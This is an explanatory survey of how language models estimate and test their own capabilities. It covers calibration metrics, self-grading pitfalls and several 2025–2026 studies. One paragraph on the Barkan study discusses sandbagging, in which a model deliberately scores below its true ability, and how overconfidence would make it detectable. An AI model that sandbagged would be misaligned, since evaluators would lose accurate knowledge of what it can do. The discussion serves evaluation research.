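# How language models map their own capabilities, and how such maps are checked

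## What a capability self-map is

A capability self-map is a record, produced wholly or partly by a large language model, of which kinds of task that model can do, how reliably, and where it fails or is dangerous. The term is a convenient label, as researchers have no standard name for such a record. Large language models are programs that answer written requests with text, computer code or actions in other software. Their developers train them on so much material that nobody can list beforehand everything a new model will be able to do. The model can help find out by answering questions about its own abilities, or by writing test tasks, attempting them and summarising the results.

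Self-reports and self-testing can both produce the entry "writes working spreadsheet formulas, 80%". In a *self-report*, 80% is the model's forecast of how often it gets formulas right, given when somebody asked and without attempting any. In *self-testing*, 80% is the share of formula tasks that passed when the model attempted them, although the model may have picked the tasks.

### One entry, from claim to use

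An accounting firm reading this entry could not tell from the 80% alone whether the model can complete its workbooks overnight, unsupervised. Recent studies of spreadsheet work show how much each missing detail can change that figure.

The first dimension of a capability self-map is the kind of task. In *Back to the Future*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed the formulas, charts, pivot tables (summaries that regroup data) and conditional formatting from finished workbooks and asked models to restore them. The models did best on formulas and almost always failed on pivot tables. In the full collection, 67.5% of tasks involved formulas and 0.8% involved pivot tables, so an average score would mostly have measured formula writing. The researchers rebalanced the mix for their 150-task test.

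The tools a model uses matter as much. On the briefest requests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 18.7% using the Python library openpyxl, 19.3% using Microsoft's Office.js interface and 33.7% using VBA, Excel's own macro language. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude with openpyxl (20.0%) and much worse with VBA (22.8%). Which model is better at spreadsheets therefore depends on the interface, which a carelessly written entry would leave out.

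A capability self-map also depends on what counts as "working". *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) is a set of 321 business tasks, some of which ask a model to complete a partly filled template. On these template tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 put the right value in 92% of the cells it had to change, but it got every cell right in only 53% of the tasks. On debugging tasks, where the model must find and repair errors, it got every cell right in 12%. Neither template figure can be calculated from the other, because the relationship depends on how mistakes are spread across workbooks. A template task involves about 66 changed cells on average, so if mistakes fell at random, a model with 92% of cells right would almost never complete a whole template correctly. The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in some workbooks.

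A success rate also doesn't show how successes are distributed across attempts, which matters because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore separates confidence in a single response from confidence in the underlying capability. An 80% rate could mean that the model always solves eight tasks in ten and never the other two, or that it solves each task four times in five. A second attempt helps only in the latter case, where it raises the chance of at least one success on a task to 96% if the attempts are independent.

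A pass rate measured on more tasks is more precise. Passing 40 of 50 tasks is consistent with a true rate of about 67% to 89%, while passing 400 of 500 narrows the range to about 76% to 83%. The measured rate also applies only to the model version tested, so Claude Opus 4.6's scores do not carry over to the newer models Anthropic has released since.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluation should record, which covers most of these points: the model's name and version, its settings, tools and computing budget, the task, the metric, the statistical uncertainty, and who or what judged the answers. A usable entry, with invented figures, might read: "In each task, Model M, version 2.1, was given a one-sheet workbook and a request that named the target cells. It worked through VBA, with at most ten steps and one attempt.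 In 400 of 500 tasks (95% interval 76% to 83%), the values of its formulas all matched an accountant's answers."

If the model gets each such formula right 80% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a workbook that needs ten of them without a mistake about 11% of the time. If errors tend to cluster in the same workbooks, that figure would be higher, but never above 80%. The firm could reasonably use the model for drafts that an accountant checks, but not for unattended work.

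### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The formula entry describes a *capability*. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) roughly define a model as capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do. In their example, a model knows how to teach someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains. A map that counted its refusals as failures would list the ability as absent, even though a user who got around them would find that the model has it. Evaluators therefore work on *elicitation*, which uses prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out a model's best performance.

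Tendencies can also spoil performance on harmless tasks. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a system that is good at assigning staff to jobs but has a bias about age or gender, and so produces poor allocations that it could have avoided. They model capabilities and propensities with different formulas. For a capability, they use a standard curve from educational testing, σ(a(θ − b)), to give the chance of success. Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition, and σ is a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, θ is the model's level of that propensity, and success requires it to be between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. The chance of success is then proportional to σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂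 − θ)), which rises and then falls as θ increases.

The researchers give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the option with the highest expected value, even if they can calculate it. The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other and found that estimates of propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. Some of the tendencies were artificial, such as a preference for red over blue, so the result is stronger evidence about the method than about everyday behaviour.

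*PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general capability is largely independent of its tendency towards unsafe acts, so a map of its strengths cannot replace a separate assessment of that tendency.

A developer's report on its own model is a different kind of document from a self-map. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for instance, compares a coding model's test scores with those of human experts and other models. It also assesses one propensity, whether the model contradicts what it has learned. The developer is responsible for such a report, which contains a self-map only where the model wrote tasks, graded answers or judged its own abilities.

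### Why anyone wants such a map

Most testing relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, but benchmarks become less useful over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score near the highest level yet reached and so close together that chance could explain the differences. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

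The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a benchmark of n tasks as though it had only √n. Scores of 92% and 90% on 1,000 tasks then give an index of about 0.93, compared with about 0.09 if all 1,000 tasks are counted. When they counted every task, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking of benchmarks changed little. The underlying problem is less in doubt. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which GPT-4 came close to 100% with suitable prompting. A model that writes tasks on demand would at least supply new questions.

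A capability self-map might also supply questions that nobody had thought of. Saxon and colleagues describe how a Canadian court held Air Canada liable for a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised against company policy. They argue that general benchmark scores would hardly have predicted that failure, and that people use models in too many areas to cover with hand-built tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, make the same complaint about "unknown unknowns", the things a benchmark's designers do not think to include. They propose having a model come up with the tasks.

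### One model in three roles

Every tested entry involves a *subject model*, which is the model being tested, a *test writer*, which proposes the tasks, and a *grader*, which decides whether an answer is correct. The grader can be a program, a model or a person. An *outside checker* compares the results with answers or grades obtained without relying on the subject model. Lu and colleagues call their test writer the "scientist". In their main demonstration, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, filled the first three roles. It wrote the tasks, attempted them and graded the open-ended ones that a simple program could not score.

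In the formula entry, for example, the model might confuse the spreadsheet function for the standard deviation of a sample with the one for a whole population. It writes a task that calls for the first, puts the second into the answer key, makes the same mistake in its attempt, and marks the attempt correct. The map then includes a false success, and repeating the test will not expose the error. Carro and colleagues therefore advise that a model serving as evaluator should ideally be neither the model under test nor one from its family. They also distinguish the evaluator from the annotator, who supplies correct answers before the test begins. The tested model's mistakes can enter at either stage.

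Saxon and colleagues ask the general question, "How can a system measure capabilities we don't know it has?" They warn against relying on the system being analyzed to verify itself, and compare this to a demonstration by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He hid a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Because each new version of the compiler was compiled by the previous one, the back door survived even when the source code was clean.

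Their proposed solution is to let a model expand a task description into many test cases, but to test only objectively verifiable properties and have something external check them. For an airline chatbot, one model could play a mischievous child or a stranded, angry traveller, while an expert on the airline's policy supplies the rules and a program checks each reply against them.

The evidence they cited against model graders, that GPT-4 had failed to match human annotators at verifying claims, was preliminary and is now old. Newer models may grade much better, but the argument still holds, because a grader that shares the subject's mistakes will miss them however capable it is. Lu and colleagues give a reason for more optimism, which is that recognising a correct solution is often easier than producing one. But Saxon and colleagues point to mounting evidence that models can write questions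 they then fail to answer correctly. How much trust a self-graded entry deserves probably depends on the task. A program can run a formula and compare its value with a known answer, but judging whether a revenue forecast is sensible takes much of the skill needed to write one.

### How to score a model's judgement of itself

Self-reports also need checking, because a stated probability means little until someone compares it with results. *Advance confidence* is the probability of success that a model gives before it tries a task. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of computer tasks, showed each model only the instruction for a task, asked five times for a number between 0 and 1, and averaged the answers. It then compared that average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

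*Overconfidence* is the average predicted success rate minus the actual one. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated model passes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell the tasks a model will pass from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen pass received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

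Three patterns of stated confidence give quite different results for a hypothetical model that passes six of ten tasks. The last column shows the Brier score, which *Blind Spots* also uses. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better.

| Stated confidence | Average prediction | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
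|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 30 points | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 90% on the six passes, 70% on the four failures | 82% | 22 points | 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% on every task | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Suppose a model passes six of ten tasks. If it predicts a 90% chance of success on every task, it overestimates itself by 30 points and doesn't help a user choose which tasks to assign. If it predicts 90% on the tasks it passes and 70% on those it fails, it still overestimates itself by 22 points on average, and it is poorly calibrated because it fails every task it rated at 70%. But it rates every pass above every failure, so a user who assigned it only the tasks rated above 80% would see no failures. A constant prediction of 60% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user choose tasks, though it would help someone who only needs to plan for the total number of failures.

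To find that 80% cut-off, the user needs to know which tasks the model passed. *Position* (2026), which treats calibration as a form of self-description, notes that the model cannot compute this itself, because judging whether an answer is correct requires an external source of ground truth.

Averages can hide errors in opposite directions. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Small samples can also mislead, since six passes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. The 30 points of overconfidence in the table could therefore be anywhere from about 7 to 59. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured overconfidence and AUROC on 1,140 Python programming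 tasks and found that every model they tested was overconfident.

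## Asking a model whether it will succeed before it tries

The 1,140 Python tasks come from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark in which a model writes one function from a written description. For each task, Barkan and colleagues sent the same model two separate requests. In one, they showed the task, told the model not to solve it, and asked for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that a single attempt would be correct. In the other, they asked for the function and ran the benchmark's tests to check whether it worked. They then compared the percentages with the test results to calculate the model's overconfidence and its AUROC.

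When the researchers asked a model for a percentage, they also warned it that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They wanted careful estimates without telling the models outright to avoid overconfidence. Asking without the warning might well produce higher estimates.

Reasoning models complicate this procedure. Before answering, they write out working that the person asking often cannot see, and on a short task that working can contain the whole solution. If a model has already written the function, its percentage describes an existing answer and is no longer a forecast. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the reasoning allowance to zero on these tasks, which made the percentages forecasts but also meant testing the models without one of their main aids.

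### Short tasks and contracts

The researchers tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. All the models were overconfident, but most separated passes from failures better than chance. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure. However, the least capable Claude models had a low AUROC, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

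In a second experiment, the models had to act on their estimates. Each played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Every offer was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for a correct function and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and learned the result. It could see the whole history when considering the next offer, and the instructions told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

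The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so that every model had a 50% chance of success on each offer. Each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable offers. (GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the researchers had built the sequences, so they had to swap a few tasks.) The design leaves out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model could therefore choose well by recognising tasks that are hard for any model, without knowing anything specific to its own abilities.

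Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's predictions stayed far too high, it kept accepting contracts about as often as before, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profit rose. The Claude Sonnet models as a group and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end than at the start, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model's average prediction fell to 50%, despite repeated failures.

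Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it turned down more offers. Its AUROC did not improve, so it did not get better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. When half of the offers are solvable, the average profit per offer is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks accepted and the share of unsolvable tasks accepted. A model that accepts everything earns nothing, even if its percentages rank the tasks well. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents per offer, and a perfect forecaster earns 50 cents.

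Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate also fell much further than its stated confidence, which suggests that it was giving more weight to losses than to gains. The researchers measured this by looking for a cut-off, a percentage above which a model accepted and below which it declined. Most decisions fitted one. At the cut-off p, accepting and declining are equally good for the model, so if u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars,

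p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −p/(1 − p). A model with a cut-off of 80% treats losing $1 as four times as bad as gaining $1 is good. All the models were risk-averse to some degree.

The model's percentages predicted its decisions here, which is evidence that they are connected to what it does. The evidence would be stronger if the model had given the percentage and the decision in separate replies, because it is easy for the two to agree when they appear in the same one.

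### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a model estimates an 80% chance of success on contracts where the true chance is 50%. If success earns $1 and failure loses $1, the estimate implies an average profit of 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = 60 cents per contract, but the actual average is zero. If failure loses $2 instead, the estimate implies an average profit of 40 cents, but the actual average is a loss of 50 cents. The same 30 points of overconfidence therefore produce a shortfall of 60 cents per contract in the first case and 90 cents in the second. In general, if success earns $1, failure loses L dollars, and the model overstates its chance by d, the average shortfall is (1 + L) × d dollars per contract.

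| Cost of a failure | Chance needed to break even | Profit expected at 80% | Profit earned at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 33% | $0.70 | $0.25 |
| $1 | 50% | $0.60 | $0 |
| $2 | 67% | $0.40 | −$0.50 |
| $4 | 80% | $0 | −$1.50 |
| $9 | 90% | −$1.00 | −$4.00 |

The error leads to a bad decision only when the break-even chance lies between the true chance and the stated one. When failure costs 50 cents, the model should accept anyway. When it costs $9, the model declines, as it should. When it costs between $1 and $4, the model accepts work that loses money on average. Risk aversion can offset some of this. If a model accepts only tasks it rates above 80%, and it succeeds at half of the tasks it rates at 80%, its cut-off happens to be right when failure costs $1. A user with results from similar tasks could also deliberately set a higher cut-off.

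Overconfidence would also hamper sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability. Barkan and colleagues point out that to hit a chosen score, a model must know which questions it could have answered. A model that estimated its success rate at 80% and aimed for 40% would spoil half its answers, but if its true rate were 50%, it would score only 25%. The researchers think this undershooting would probably be large enough to detect in the models they tested.

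### Estimates during long tasks

Tasks that take many steps avoid the problem of hidden reasoning, because a model can't repair a program before opening its files. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in software projects. Models could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or some Python code. They gave a new estimate of their chance of fixing the bug after each call, and a final one after submitting. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

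The researchers tested five OpenAI configurations (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five Claude configurations, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Most models' estimates did not improve as they became familiar with each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. All the Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of the other models, and sometimes worse.

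The AUROC of the Sonnet models rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened at first and then narrowed. Several Sonnet models recovered much of the lost AUROC when asked to reflect on the finished work. Most of the OpenAI models, by contrast, became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of task apart as they progressed.

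Reviewing finished work does not reliably improve the estimates either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents (models that act through software tools) to estimate the chance of success before, during and after tasks. Some agents succeeded 22% of the time but predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than those from an ordinary review afterwards, although the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

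Even when an agent's confidence midway through a task helps predict whether it will succeed, it may add little to what an observer can already see. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small agents, built on older Qwen2.5 models, on simulated household chores. Among runs of the same chore, the agents' confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.65. The number of steps taken so far did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other, presumably because a run that drags on is usually going badly. Anyone using mid-task confidence should therefore check that it predicts failure better than the step count does.

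### Models of 2026

Newer models are still overconfident on the tasks researchers have tried. *Blind Spots* covers GLM-5.2, a large model with openly available weights, and two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for command-line work. The predicted rates below are each model's actual success rate plus its reported overconfidence.

| Model | Benchmark | Actual success | Predicted success | Overconfidence |
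|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 42% | 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | 62% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | 32% | 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (harder) | 22% | 63% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the models' actual success rates span 31 points, but their predictions span only 9. GLM-5.2 made the highest predictions on both benchmarks, so it is less overconfident only because it succeeds more often. All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but not by enough.

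Two tasks show how uneven the forecasts can be. On one that involved setting up a login system, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On the other, GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once. Both forecasts were fairly close on the second task, so a user who had seen only that task would have trusted both models' forecasts.

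A much stronger model predicted its own success less accurately on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It gave a probability for each one. Over the next three weeks, copies of the model worked on the conjectures using web search and calculation tools, while other copies reviewed the work. Thirteen problems were dropped, some because they turned out to be already solved and others because they were incorrectly worded.

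The model's probabilities for the remaining 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10.3%. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed all nine, although some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library does not yet cover. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by answering 50% every time.

The probabilities were more useful for ranking. The model solved four of the 17 problems that were rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, the 95% interval is roughly 0.52 to 0.91. The successes were also not independent, because five came from two groups of linked problems solved by shared arguments. This is suggestive evidence that a mathematician could use the ratings to decide which problems to try first.

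The 51-point gap does not apply to ordinary use. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or higher, which favors problems where it overestimated its chances of success. Open conjectures are also an extreme case, because nobody knows how hard they are until someone solves them. The study covers one model in one field and cannot show whether the model's estimates below 50% were accurate.

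### Asking about effort, ability or self-belief

Other questions might work better than asking a model for a percentage. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) drew its questions from a psychological theory of how people appraise situations. It tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics, translation and judging emotions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding, ability and self-esteem from 1 to 10, as well as how pleasant the task was and how relevant it was to the model's goals. The paper treats these ratings only as signals and does not claim that the models feel effort or esteem.

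Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by an average of 6.7 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) for commercial models and 8.9 for open ones. These averages somewhat overstate the advantage, because the best of several ratings was picked for each model after seeing the results. Effort was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recalling facts. Ratings of pleasantness, esteem and relevance added little.

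All of those ratings came after the answer. To test whether considering effort also helps beforehand, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models decline questions from the harder set after reflecting on their confidence, effort or ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, it got 35.2% of its attempted questions right after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45.7% after reflecting on confidence and 46.9% after reflecting on effort. For the other four models, effort improved on confidence by less than half a point at most, and Llama 3.3 did slightly worse with effort. The researchers describe the improvements from reflection as substantial across all the models, but effort has a clear advantage over confidence only for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

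In the same test, Gemini 3 Flash gave more informative ratings before answering when it reflected on effort or ability, but it hardly ever declined the questions it would get wrong. Someone building a capability self-map could still use such ratings by setting a cut-off for which questions the model answers, instead of leaving that decision to the model.

General questions about self-belief do much worse. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, a ten-item psychological questionnaire that measures how strongly people believe they can cope with difficulties. Respondents rate statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort" from 1 to 4, so totals run from 10 to 40. The models filled it in once without any task and once each after mathematics, common-sense and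 summarising tasks.

When the researchers repeated the questionnaire three times, 95% of the item scores were identical each time. This stability doesn't show that the answers were accurate. Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18, yet both answered every mathematics and common-sense question correctly. Qwen3-30B scored 10, the minimum, with no task and 30 after three mathematics questions. Gemma 3 27B lowered its total from 21 to 10 when the researchers kept asking whether it was sure.

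The study had only three questions of each kind, and all ten models got full marks on two of the three kinds, so it cannot show how closely self-belief tracks ability. It does show that the questionnaire is poorly suited to measuring this. Some items ask about staying calm or sticking to one's aims, and models that had learned to deny having human qualities rated themselves low. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect communication style more than competence.

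### Screening out empty answers

Some answers contain no information about individual tasks. In a small test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, one agent gave exactly 0.50 on every task before its first step. Psychologists have a similar problem with people who agree with every statement on a personality questionnaire, so they check the pattern of answers before interpreting the scores. In April 2026, Cacioli applied that idea to 20 models and 524 test items in *Before You Interpret the Profile* and declared the confidence signals of four models invalid.

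*Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), a corrected paper, has since replaced that one and changed its main result. In April, the most striking case was DeepSeek-R1, which appeared confident when wrong and doubtful when right because the testing software had recorded its 71 refusals to answer as confident wrong answers. The new analysis drops the 72 items that needed free-text answers, where the grading was also unreliable. On the remaining 452 items, it rates one model invalid, four indeterminate and 15 valid.

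The screen works on a simple table. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it, and Cacioli counted how often it kept wrong answers and how often it withdrew right ones. Three patterns raise a flag:

- The model keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, so its confidence hardly ever warns of a mistake.
- It withdraws at least half of its right answers, so acting on its doubts would throw away most of its good work.
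- It withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones, so its confidence points the wrong way.

A flag makes the signal invalid only if a confidence interval rules out a milder interpretation. To count as valid, a model must have no flags and withdraw wrong answers detectably more often than right ones. DeepSeek-R1 is still invalid, but for a different reason than in April: it withdrew 95% of its correct answers.

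These models judged answers they had already given, but the same table works for confidence stated in advance once the evaluator picks a percentage above which an estimate counts as high. This cutoff can determine whether a model is classified as valid. When 33 models gave percentages on multiple-choice knowledge questions, 24 were invalid with a cutoff of 50%, because nearly all their estimates were above it. With a cutoff of 90% or 95%, 28 or 29 of the 33 were valid. The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected would also fail at 50%, since the selection rule left none below it, even though they ranked the problems better than chance.

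Strong models are hard to screen because they make few mistakes. The screen can't rule a model's signal invalid unless the model gives at least 35 wrong answers, even if it keeps all of them. One Qwen reasoning model kept 26 of its 27 wrong answers, which were too few for an invalid verdict. Many verdicts are also unstable. When Cacioli reran the screen on random halves of the items, only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also settled several of the rules after seeing these data, so the screen still needs to be tested on new models.

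Passing the screen is weak evidence that a model's confidence estimates are good. In simulations with 40 errors, a model that kept 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones usually passed. Gemma 3 12B passed at a cut of 95% with an AUROC of 0.505, barely better than guessing. The screen does not measure overconfidence, so a model whose estimates are all 30 points too high can pass as long as they vary with success. It also cannot show whether a signal fails because of training, the wording of the question or something else.

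A verdict also applies only to the question the evaluator asked. DeepSeek-R1 failed when it had to keep or withdraw its answers, but its AUROC was 0.77 when it gave percentages on the knowledge questions. Three Gemma models passed on the keep-or-withdraw question but failed on percentages at cut-offs of both 50% and 90%. An evaluator therefore has to screen a model's advance confidence with the same wording, kind of task and cut-off that the capability self-map will use.

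## Why models misjudge their own abilities

*Privileged self-knowledge* is information about a model's own success that the model has and an outside predictor lacks. A student forecasting an exam result has this kind of information, because they know things the examiner doesn't, such as which chapters they skipped. If a model had it too, its forecasts would be worth collecting even when they were 20 or 30 points too high, because nobody else could supply them.

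A model can predict which questions it will answer correctly better than chance without any self-knowledge, because it may just be recognising hard questions. Evaluators can test for self-knowledge by checking whether the model predicts its own success better than another model with the same information and training can predict it. A single comparison can mislead if the other model is a better or worse forecaster in general, so the cleanest design has two models predict both themselves and each other.

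### Two models predicting themselves and each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used this design with Meta's Llama3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The two models have the same number of layers and layer width, so training should affect them similarly. Both answered questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and another model graded the responses using the correct answers.

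The researchers then trained predictors from each model, using about 10,000 graded records from the model whose success they wanted to predict. Each predictor answered yes or no to whether that model would be correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" was its confidence. Some predictors saw only the question, so their confidence was a forecast, while others also saw the response. The researchers tested the predictors on about 3,500 other questions. Accuracy in the table is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were right.

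| Model predicted | Predictor | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, response shown | AUROC, response shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

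From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. The two models were also nearly tied on AUROC, a more informative measure, with 0.747 for Llama and 0.753 for Qwen.

Qwen ranked its own successes somewhat better than Llama ranked them (0.763 against 0.732). Part of this lead probably comes from general forecasting skill rather than self-knowledge, because Qwen was also slightly better than Llama at ranking Llama's successes. Averaging over both models cancels out the difference in skill. On average, a model then predicts its own successes about 0.01 better than the other model does when the predictors see only the question, and about 0.02 worse when they see the response.

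Seeing the response helped Qwen most when it judged Llama. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly, so it can often spot Llama's mistakes from its knowledge of the subject. Knowing the subject helped more than having produced the answer.

Training could have overwritten what the models knew about themselves, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five smaller models without any training. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five. Gemma3-4B's judgements of its own correctness had an AUROC of 0.587, while Qwen3-8B's judgements of Gemma3-4B reached 0.822.

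### One predictor for many models

If a model has no advantage in predicting its own performance, other models' records might be as useful as its own. Xiao and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded MMLU responses of eight models, each labelled by model. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record, and kept the total amount of training the same. All the predictors saw the responses.

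The shared predictor did better on all eight models, raising the average AUROC from 0.825 to 0.866. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.867 against 0.835). On Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini itself. The advantage remained when the predictors were given only the question. For Llama3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.781 with the shared predictor and 0.735 with the separate one.

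Much of what the shared predictor learned seems to apply to language models in general. When the researchers removed the models' names from a version that saw the question and the chosen answer, its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the 74.5% of a predictor trained on a single model.

The shared predictor generalized less well to new kinds of question than to new models. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it ranked questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 and 0.895). But its probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Fitting a curve from predicted probability to actual success rate on 5% of the TriviaQA records, roughly 700 questions, cut the error to 3.1 points and left the AUROC unchanged.

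Someone building a capability self-map could try the same correction on a model's own forecasts. A few hundred graded tasks from a new area may be enough to bring the percentages to the right level. The correction can't help much if the model ranks the tasks badly, because a curve that only rises doesn't change their order.

### Where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons like these can hide self-knowledge, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They tested three Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems.

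Suppose an outsider could tell perfectly whether it would get a factual question right, and predicted the same result for the subject. Its predictions would be correct about 80% of the time, even if it knew nothing about the subject. The subject might have an equally good signal about its own success and still show little advantage over the outsider.

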